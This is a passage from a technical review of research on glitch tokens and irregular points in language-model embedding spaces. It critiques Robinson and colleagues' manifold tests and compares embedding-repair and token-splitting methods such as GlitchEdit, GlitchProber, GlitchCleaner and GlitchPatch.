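Robinson and colleagues say that GPT-2's irregular tokens can only begin a word, but they mark only 45 of the 68 they list this way. The others include word endings such as "otally" and "uddled". They describe nearly all of Pythia's irregular tokens as fragments or short, meaningless strings, but about 30 of the 54 are whole words, such as " Hebrew", " chairman" and " reasonable". The irregular tokens in Llemma and Mistral are a mixture of word beginnings and fragments.

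GPT-2's list contains 66 different strings, with "laughable" and "Thankfully" each appearing twice. About two thirds are whole words or names, including "Disney", "efficient", " playground" and " donor". Robinson and colleagues did not check how well the model handles these words, but there is little reason to expect trouble, since GPT2-small copied most of the ordinary English words in Rumbelow and Watkins's test.

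There seems to be no published count of how many irregular tokens are also under-trained. The tokens most likely to be both are fragments such as " subsequ" and " perpet" in GPT-2, or " carboh" and " ridic" in Pythia. Like " includ", they may be left over from the merging process.

Even if every irregular token were a glitch token, a search for irregular tokens would miss most glitch tokens in some models. Robinson and colleagues found 40 irregular tokens in Mistral 7B. If the version they tested has about as many glitch tokens as the 302 known in v0.3, those 40 could include at most about 13% of them.

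### Do singular points mark words with several meanings?

Robinson and colleagues favour the explanation that singular points reflect words with several meanings, which has little to do with training frequency. They cite a 2020 study of word embeddings by Jakubowski, Gasic and Zibrowius that proposed this idea. A word like "bank" belongs with words about money and with words about rivers. If each group forms its own smooth surface, "bank" could lie where the two surfaces touch, and that point would be singular.

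Some irregular tokens fit this idea. Robinson and colleagues mention " affect" and " monitor", which can be nouns or verbs, and "aunder", which forms part of "launder", a word that can apply to clothes or money. They also point to "ly" in Mistral, which looks like a narrow connection between two groups of word pieces when its surroundings are plotted in three dimensions. But reducing 4,096 dimensions to three can make a smooth shape look pinched or pointed.

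The examples are weak evidence because many common English words have several meanings. The list also includes " Malaysian", " handwritten" and "Thankfully", which have few meanings. A fair test would compare the number of dictionary meanings of irregular tokens with that of other tokens of similar frequency, and Robinson and colleagues did not do this.

They also argue that the fibre bundle test fails more often at larger radii, which would fit the idea of multiple meanings. But they report 13 failures at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

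The differences between models are harder to explain. Robinson and colleagues say that Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but no readable token appears on both models' lists. The meanings of "monitor" don't depend on the model, yet the word is irregular only in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to training, but we would also expect them if many of the failures were due to chance. Glitch tokens, by contrast, often recur in models with the same vocabulary, such as the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

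If singular points do mark words with several meanings, they are unlikely to be good markers of glitch tokens, because a model has learned more than one use of an ambiguous word but has usually learned too little about a glitch token.

### Do short vectors distort the measurements?

Robinson and colleagues have a second argument against a smooth surface, which does not depend on individual tokens failing the test. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but their estimates vary widely. An earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), found a median local dimension of 498 for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens and 15.8 for tokens containing a digit. The later paper estimates the dimension separately at smaller and larger radii, and the medians for GPT-2 are 389 and 14 respectively.

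In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) found that a group of short vectors causes most of the high estimates. In a space with many dimensions, two ordinary vectors of length 1 are usually almost at right angles, so they are about 1.41 apart. A very short vector is only about 1 away from every ordinary one. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore mostly short vectors, all at nearly the same distance.

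This makes the number of neighbours rise very steeply. If a token's 10th neighbour is at a distance of 1.01 and its 100th is at 1.04, the slope between them is about 79, whatever the dimension of the surface where most tokens lie.

Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' published test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then repeated it after removing the shortest tenth of the vocabulary.

| | All tokens | Without the shortest tenth |
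|---|---|---|
| Median dimension at smaller radii | 507 | 41 |
| Median dimension at larger radii | 46 | 57 |
| Share with a dimension above 300 at smaller radii | 82% | 0% |
| Tokens that fail the manifold test | 3 | 2 |

Removing the short vectors eliminated the very high dimensions but barely changed the number of irregular tokens, so the short vectors can't explain most of these failures. Quemy doesn't offer another explanation. An uncorrected test at the 0.001 level would also produce about three failures in 4,000 by chance.

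Quemy also divided each vocabulary into regions of up to 800 tokens and measured each region's dimension with a different estimator. Without the shortest tenth of tokens, the typical region's dimension was within about 10% of the whole vocabulary's. This weakens the argument from varying dimension, although an average over hundreds of tokens could hide differences between individual ones.

This group of short vectors contains 50 of the 97 GPT-2 tokens that prompting has confirmed as under-trained, and all 36 such tokens in Pythia 6.9B. But most short vectors in GPT-2 belong to common tokens, so removing the shortest tenth removes common tokens too.

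The short vectors mainly affect the estimates for other tokens. Using another estimator, Quemy found a median local dimension of 14 for the short vectors, but estimates above 300 for more than half of the longest quarter of GPT-2's vectors. A high local dimension is therefore poor evidence that a token is under-trained, because it may only reflect a long vector whose nearest neighbours are short.

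### When do singular points carry through to the output?

Singular points in the input space would matter little if the model's layers smoothed them out. Robinson and colleagues prove a theorem about when this does not happen. It uses four quantities:

- w is the number of tokens in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at once.
- m is the number of output tokens that we collect.
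- ℓ is the number of dimensions in the embedding space.
- d is the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain the whole token space.

The theorem requires that

m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m

If both conditions hold, a "generic" transformer (the type of network behind these models) preserves the topology of the space of input sequences. Topology means the properties that bending and stretching don't change, such as dimension and the points where surfaces meet. The singular points therefore remain in the output.

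We can rewrite the first condition as 2wd < mℓ. A sequence of w tokens can vary in up to wd dimensions, and m output tokens provide mℓ dimensions to record that variation. The factor of 2 is there to prevent crossings, where different inputs produce the same output. A loop of string is one-dimensional, and on a flat table it may have to cross itself. In three dimensions, which is more than twice one, a slight nudge can remove any crossing.

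For Mistral, Robinson and colleagues use the median dimension at smaller radii, 48, as d. Since w and ℓ are both 4,096, m must be greater than 2 × 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. The next table gives the number of tokens needed for each model.

| Model | ℓ | w | Output tokens needed, smaller radii | Output tokens needed, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,038 | 38 |
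| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 97 | 13 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 217 | 11 |

GPT-2 and Llemma don't meet the conditions at smaller radii because they would need more output tokens than their context windows can hold. All four models meet the conditions at larger radii.

The median is a questionable choice for d, because the manifold has to contain every token and half of the tokens have a higher estimated dimension. This probably doesn't matter for Mistral and Pythia, because they would meet the conditions with any d below 2,048 and three quarters of their estimates are at most 235. But the short vectors may explain GPT-2's failure at smaller radii. With Quemy's estimate of 41 instead of 389, GPT-2 would need only 110 output tokens.

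Robinson and colleagues also argue that adding context does not reliably remove the singular points. Suppose the token space has dimension 5 near one token and 8 near another. The space of two-token sequences then has dimension 10, 13 or 16, depending on the two tokens, so it is no smoother than the token space.

#### What "generic" leaves open

The theorem rests on a proof in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025). The result holds for a "residual" set of functions, meaning one that contains the intersection of countably many open, dense sets. A set is dense if every function has members of the set arbitrarily close to it.

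A particular trained model may still be an exception. The irrational numbers form a residual set, for example, but 1/2 is not one of them. A generic property can also be very unlikely, because some residual sets of real numbers have total length zero, and a number picked at random would almost certainly be outside them.

The proof covers all smooth functions, but transformers of a given design are only a small family of these, and a property that holds for generic smooth functions could fail for the whole family. Training also doesn't pick functions at random. Applying the theorem to Mistral would require showing that Mistral's own function belongs to the residual set, which Robinson and colleagues have not done.

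The proof also assumes that the model passes an exact vector from one step to the next. A real model picks one token at each step and continues from that token's embedding. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can determine which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This can make an answer unstable even if the embedding space is smooth.

#### Survival is not instability

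Even if the theorem applies to a model, it doesn't show that the model's answers are unstable. A function that returns its input unchanged preserves every singular point, yet a small change in its input never causes a large change in its output. The theorem concerns topology, which doesn't determine how far apart two outputs are.

In 2024, Robinson, Dey and Sweet made a simpler argument: a transformer's layers are continuous functions, so sudden changes in the dimension of the input space must make the model sensitive to small changes in its input. But continuity means that small enough changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A continuous function can still be very steep, and we can't infer how steep it is from the local dimension.

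### Recovering the token space from prompts

Robinson, Dey and Kushner did test a model's output, to see whether someone without access to its embeddings could reconstruct the topology of its token space from its answers. They gave Llemma 7B each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt, collected 30 output tokens, and estimated the three highest probabilities at each position. They used the resulting 90 numbers as the token's coordinates in a new space. They took 28 as an upper limit for d, so 2d was at most 56 and 90 coordinates were enough.

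The local dimensions in the new space were close to those of the original embeddings at larger radii, although sampling noise pulled many of them towards 10. Tokens with very few neighbours in the original space also tended to have unusually low dimensions in the new one. This suggests that the arrangement of the input embeddings affects what Llemma writes.

The experiment provides no clear evidence that singular points survive in the output. Robinson, Dey and Kushner checked only whether dimension was preserved, because checking the full topology is extremely difficult. The original embeddings typically had one dimension at smaller radii and another at larger radii, with a bend between them. The new space did not clearly show these changes, so the researchers gave each token a single dimension there, though sampling noise could have hidden the bends.

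Some of the answers were strange, and Robinson, Dey and Kushner suggest that the method may be finding glitch tokens. A token for a single byte produced a 1 followed by a long row of zeros, and a closing curly bracket produced only spaces. But a single token gives a model very little context. Llemma continued "ot" with "ally", which makes sense as part of "totally". Robinson, Dey and Kushner did not ask the model to repeat the tokens, so these answers don't show whether any of the tokens is a glitch token.

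### Has anyone tested the prediction?

Robinson and colleagues leave it to "future experiments" to show how irregular tokens affect a model's answers. Their supplement contains proofs, plots and complete lists of irregular tokens, but no answers from any model. Their conference poster goes further than the paper by listing glitch tokens among the things that irregular tokens may explain.

A direct test would not be difficult. A researcher could write pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one containing an irregular token and the other a regular token of similar frequency, then give the model each prompt many times. If the prediction is right, answers to the irregular-token prompts should vary more.

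The closest experiment so far is in a logic paper, *A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026). Poernomo sampled 300 continuations of "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The continuations fell into two groups, one about a financial bank and one about a riverbank. GPT2-small's continuations showed no such split, perhaps because they were too incoherent to keep to one meaning of "bank".

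When the model had to connect the same sentence to one about a manager unlocking the doors for the last customers, it almost stopped mentioning the riverbank. Context can therefore determine which meaning a model uses, whether or not it removes a singular point from the embedding space.

The experiment doesn't connect this behaviour to the embeddings, because OpenAI has not published them for this model. Poernomo also warns that a space can have singular points without the model's continuations splitting into separate groups. The paper lists comparing such splits with Robinson and colleagues' irregular tokens as future work.

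## Does repairing or bypassing the embedding restore normal behaviour?

Repairing or bypassing the embedding usually restores normal behaviour. In ten recent models, replacing a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text fixed 85% of failures on average, and rewriting the token's embedding fixed 58%. These results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between position and failure, because if a bad vector makes the model fail, replacing or avoiding it should fix the failure. But they don't show what was wrong with the vector, which need not have been a geometric outlier.

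Tang and colleagues compared four repair methods, including two they had developed. They counted a token as fixed if the model could then repeat it, spell it and give its length.

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate, ten models | Range across models | Rate first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% | 50.8–66.4% | – |
| GlitchProber | Activations in middle and later layers | 24.6% | 12.4–36.2% | 50.1% |
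| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small module to those layers | 70.7% | 59.1–81.3% | 86.9% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that the model reads | 85.1% | 80.5–91.0% | 85.1% |

### Rewriting the embedding

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, mixes a glitch token's vector with those of nearby normal tokens. For example, if a glitch token lies at (0.2, 0) and its normal neighbours average (1, 0.6), an equal mix would move it to (0.6, 0.3). GlitchEdit tries one to ten neighbours and varies their weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It keeps an edit that makes the model behave normally, and otherwise restores the original vector.

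This is the most direct test of whether the vector causes the failure, because the rest of the network stays the same. Each success suggests that the original vector contributed to the failure. Some repaired tokens may already have been close to passing, since the method can try up to 100 edits per token.

The failures are less informative, because a model can't repeat " davidjl" without a vector that identifies that string, and an average of other tokens' vectors can't encode its spelling.

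Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) show in *Token Distillation* that the choice of vector matters a great deal. They added one new token for each biomedical word to eight models, left the original parameters unchanged, and asked the models to define the words.

| Vector for the new token | Correct definitions |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same mean and spread as real vectors | 0.1% |
| Average of the vectors of the word's pieces | 18.6% |
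| Learned by Token Distillation | 74.4% |
| No new token (the word stays split into pieces) | 95.8% |

Token Distillation starts with up to 25 short passages that contain a word such as "palatable", which the tokenizer splits into " pal", "at" and "able". The method records the model's internal states after these pieces, then replaces the pieces with one new vector. It adjusts this vector until the states that follow are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Simply averaging the embeddings of the three pieces does much worse because they contain little of the meaning of "palatable", which is built up in the model's layers.

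The random vectors had ordinary values in every dimension, but the models could define almost none of the words. An ordinary position is therefore not enough for normal behaviour. The forum post *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* had already suggested that glitch tokens look like random vectors to a model, and proposed inserting invented vectors to reproduce their effects.

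The gap between 18.6% and 74.4% also shows that a poor edit can fail on a token that a better edit would repair. The tokens that GlitchEdit could not repair may need a vector that no mix of neighbours can produce.

In one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, the learned vectors produced no correct definitions. One new vector had grown so long that the model kept generating its token. This model has tied embeddings, so lengthening a token's vector raises the token's output score when the vector points in roughly the same direction as the final state. When Dobler and colleagues added a training objective that limited the vectors' norms, up to 79.5% of the definitions were correct. An extreme position in embedding space caused the failure in this case, although the researchers had added the token themselves.

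### What happens after the model reads the token

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention determines how much each position in the text draws on the others, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The numbers these parts compute are called activations.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) recorded activations while Llama 2 7B chat tried to repeat 6,425 glitch tokens, which it got wrong, and an equal number of normal tokens, which it got right. The attention values for the glitch tokens were more erratic. In Qwen 7B chat, the attention values for normal tokens were mostly between 0 and 0.2, while many of those for glitch tokens were between 0.8 and 1. The MLP activations of normal tokens clustered densely, while those of glitch tokens were widely scattered.

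In Llama 2, the differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of its 32 layers. Fan and colleagues also found larger differences in later layers of Mistral 7B, especially in the MLPs. Both groups suggest that the network amplifies a disturbance that begins with the token.

That is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. The researchers grouped the tokens by whether the model repeated them correctly. A model about to write a wrong answer must differ internally from one about to write the right answer, wherever the problem began. Activations also tend to be larger in later layers, which could increase the measured difference. Neither research team checked whether tokens with more unusual embeddings had more unusual activations.

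The activations of glitch tokens and normal tokens also overlap. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize glitch tokens from their activations, then checked its predictions by prompting the model. Their scores with and without this check imply that only 31% to 52% of the tokens the classifier flagged were glitch tokens, depending on the model. This is still two to five times the share of glitch tokens in the whole vocabulary.

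#### Correcting the activations

GlitchProber adjusts the activations of glitch tokens to bring them closer to those of normal tokens. It first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model to find two groups of neurons in the MLPs of selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2). Neurons in the active group have activations above 1 for more than 99% of the sampled tokens, while those in the quiet group never exceed 1 on the sample. When the model reads a glitch token, GlitchProber adds an amount β to the activations in the active group and divides those in the quiet group by α.

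GlitchProber calculates α and β from the average differences between glitch tokens and normal ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that sets β to 1.5 and α to 4 for every token, so an activation of 1 in the active group becomes 2.5 and an activation of 6 in the quiet group becomes 1.5. The full method fixed an average of 50.1% of glitch tokens in five models, compared with 36.8% for the simpler version.

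The simpler version's adjustments contain no information about which string the model should repeat, so when they work, that information must have come from the token's vector. More than a third of these glitch tokens therefore had vectors that identified their strings well enough for the model to repeat them.

But this doesn't show that the abnormal activations caused the failures. Random changes of the same size might also make some borderline tokens pass, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their method also affected the model more broadly, lowering Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

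#### Adding a small module

GlitchCleaner learns the correction instead of calculating it from averages. Fan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + λAB

In Llama 2, W has about 45 million numbers, while A and B together have about 60,000. The gate λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues added A and B to the MLPs of the same ten layers that GlitchProber adjusts, and trained them on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers.

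The fix rate averaged 86.9% across five models, from 69.4% in Gemma 2B to 94.8% in Mistral 7B. But Fan and colleagues trained and tested the module on the same tokens with the same prompts, so the module may have partly memorized the answers. A stricter test would be to train the module on half of the glitch tokens and measure the fix rate on the other half.

Even if the repairs rely on memorized answers, the input vectors of most repaired tokens must differ enough for the model to tell them apart. If two tokens had exactly the same vector, the module would receive the same information for both and could not make the model repeat each one correctly. The differences could be very small, though, because normalization enlarges short vectors before the first layer uses them.

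### Feeding the model other tokens

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues developed after GlitchEdit, replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, leaving both the text and the model unchanged. After this replacement, the model that had wrongly described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts gave a relevant answer.

#### Why not just delete the token?

Removing the merge rule that creates a glitch token makes the tokenizer leave the string in pieces, but it can also stop the model from handling normal words. Tang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.8-27B, in which "rastructure" is a glitch token. The tokenizer also uses "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the rule, it splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model can no longer handle the word.

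Removing the rules for all the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B fixed 40.7% of them but broke 6.5% of the normal tokens. Because there are far more normal tokens, the share of the vocabulary that failed rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

Tang and colleagues avoided this damage by keeping the tokenizer unchanged and splitting only the glitch tokens in its output. Undoing the last merge fixed 38% of glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, 42% in Qwen3.8-27B and 44% in Gemma 4 31B. Splitting them further didn't consistently help, and splitting them into characters or bytes, with no limit on length, fixed only 48% to 54%.

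The "Infrastructure" example shows that splitting a word in an unfamiliar way can itself make a model fail. If a model still fails after a glitch token is split one way, the new sequence may be the cause, so the failure doesn't rule out a problem with the original vector.

#### How GlitchPatch chooses a sequence

GlitchPatch looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the glitch token's string. It ranks them by how often the model fails on the individual tokens and on neighbouring pairs, with a small penalty for length, and keeps up to eight. Each candidate must then pass a repetition test, a spelling test and a length test. GlitchPatch scores the remaining candidates on 12 more prompts:

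U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02Δ/8

P is the number of prompts the model passes with the original token. F is the number of prompts the new sequence fixes, R is the number it breaks, and Δ is the number of extra tokens.

Suppose the model passes four of the 12 prompts with the original token, and a replacement with one extra token fixes seven of the others. The replacement scores about 0.58. If it also makes the model fail one of the original four, its score falls to 0.08. GlitchPatch picks the highest-scoring sequence, provided the score exceeds 0.05, and adds it to a lookup table if the model passes four final prompts with it. Whenever the glitch token appears in later text, the program substitutes the stored sequence.

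GlitchPatch fixed 87.5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. It still fixed 71.8% when limited to the top-ranked candidate, so trying several sequences explains only part of its success. The final evaluation also used different prompts from those GlitchPatch used to choose a sequence.

About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens (1,473) had no alternative sequence. These are short basic units or single bytes, which the tokenizer can't build from anything smaller. They probably include the bytes F5 to FF, which are among the clearest examples of untrained tokens. GlitchPatch therefore can't test whether the vectors of some of the strongest outliers cause their failures. For tokens that had alternatives, the fix rate rose from 85.4% for those with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

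### Why the reported fix rates differ

GlitchProber's average fix rate was 50.1% in its original study but 24.6% in Tang and colleagues' comparison, and GlitchCleaner's was 86.9% in its original study but 70.7% in the comparison. The original averages come from five older models, and the comparison used ten different ones. The choice of models can't fully explain the gap, because Fan and colleagues also tested GlitchCleaner on Llama 3.1 8B and reported a fix rate of 95.1%, while Tang and colleagues found 68.1% on the same model.

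The broader definition of a glitch token doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures, the averages were slightly lower, at 22.9% for GlitchProber and 68.3% for GlitchCleaner.

The prompts may matter more. Fan and colleagues' prompts included the start of the answer, "Here is the repeated string:", which Zhang and colleagues' prompt did not. Fan and colleagues found 4,743 repetition failures in Llama 2 7B chat, compared with 6,425 in the earlier study. They excluded 229 tokens that a prompt can't test properly, but even allowing for those, at least 1,453 tokens failed one test and not the other. Some of these probably failed only because of how the model began its answer, and such failures may be easy to repair.

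GlitchCleaner was also originally trained and tested on the same prompts, which raised its score. Tang and colleagues don't say which prompts they trained it on, but a lower score would be unsurprising if these differed from their test prompts.

Differences in set-up may have lowered GlitchProber's fix rates. Tang and colleagues used 2,000 normal tokens as a reference for each model, while the original method samples 10% of them, or almost 22,000 for Qwen3.8-27B. They may also have spent less effort tuning other groups' methods than their own. Fan and colleagues also list an average of 50.1% for GlitchProber, but they took its fix rates from the original paper, so their figure is not a replication.

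### What a successful bypass shows

When GlitchPatch succeeds, the rest of the network can evidently understand and write the string, but this doesn't prove that the input vector caused the original failure. In a repetition test, the replacement also gives the model familiar pieces to copy. The original token might have failed because its output vector made it hard to write, even if the model read it correctly.

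Spelling and length tests help separate these explanations. The correct answer is a series of separate letters or a number, so the model never has to output the glitch token. If the model fails these tests with the glitch token but passes with its replacement, the problem is more likely to be in how the model reads the token.

Splitting a string also makes its letters easier to identify. When Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split words that are normally single tokens into characters, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. Some of GlitchPatch's repairs may therefore work by making the task easier rather than by avoiding a faulty vector. This is less likely to explain the repetition results, where GlitchPatch fixed an average of 82.2% of failures.

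Zheng and colleagues' other results suggest that splitting a word doesn't usually help. When they randomly split the text of 20 benchmarks into unfamiliar sequences of tokens, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its original performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. So when an unfamiliar sequence works better than a glitch token, that suggests something is wrong with how the model processes the token.

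All three are instruction-tuned models. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models text split into characters, the models often understood it but treated the unfamiliar tokens as misspellings and imitated them. One began its answer to a recipe request with "I aam glade". A bypass might therefore fail in a base model such as GPT-J even if a bad input vector caused the original problem.

#### Does the model understand the text better?

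Tang and colleagues also tested whether repair helped the models predict the text that followed a glitch token. For each of the ten models, they had another language model write passages containing 1,000 glitch tokens. They then measured the prediction error on the 32 tokens after the glitch token, using the same text before and after the repair. GlitchPatch reduced this error by an average of 3.8%, compared with 2.2% for GlitchCleaner, 1.3% for GlitchEdit and 0.5% for GlitchProber.

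Easier copying or counting is a less likely explanation for this result, because the models only had to continue ordinary text. The result suggests that the models got more information about the string from the replacement tokens than from the original token. A comparison with normal tokens split in the same way would strengthen the evidence.

The repair also helped with tasks that depend on the token. Across five models, the average share of sentences copied correctly rose from 39.5% to 65.7%, and the share of relevant answers about named entities rose from 43.7% to 69.3%. Many failures remained, partly because GlitchPatch had no replacement for 10% to 22% of the tokens.

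#### Was the original vector an outlier?

A bypass can also work for tokens whose vectors show no sign of under-training. In four of the five models Jang and colleagues tested, splitting improbable token pairs at character boundaries prevented many failures, even though the tokens looked well trained by Land and Bartolo's indicators.

None of the repair studies compares how often repair works for geometric outliers with how often it works for failing tokens in ordinary positions. If unusual positions cause failures, replacing the vector should help outliers more than it helps failing tokens with similar strings in ordinary positions. If both groups improve equally, the cause may be that the vectors lack useful information, regardless of their position.

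Token Distillation would allow a better experiment than mixing neighbours. Researchers could split a glitch token's string into familiar tokens, record the model's internal states, and train a new input vector to reproduce them. They could then move this vector towards the old position in small steps and record when the failure returned. As a control, they would need to move it equally far in other directions, because any large enough change might destroy the information in the vector. No published study appears to have tried this on glitch tokens.
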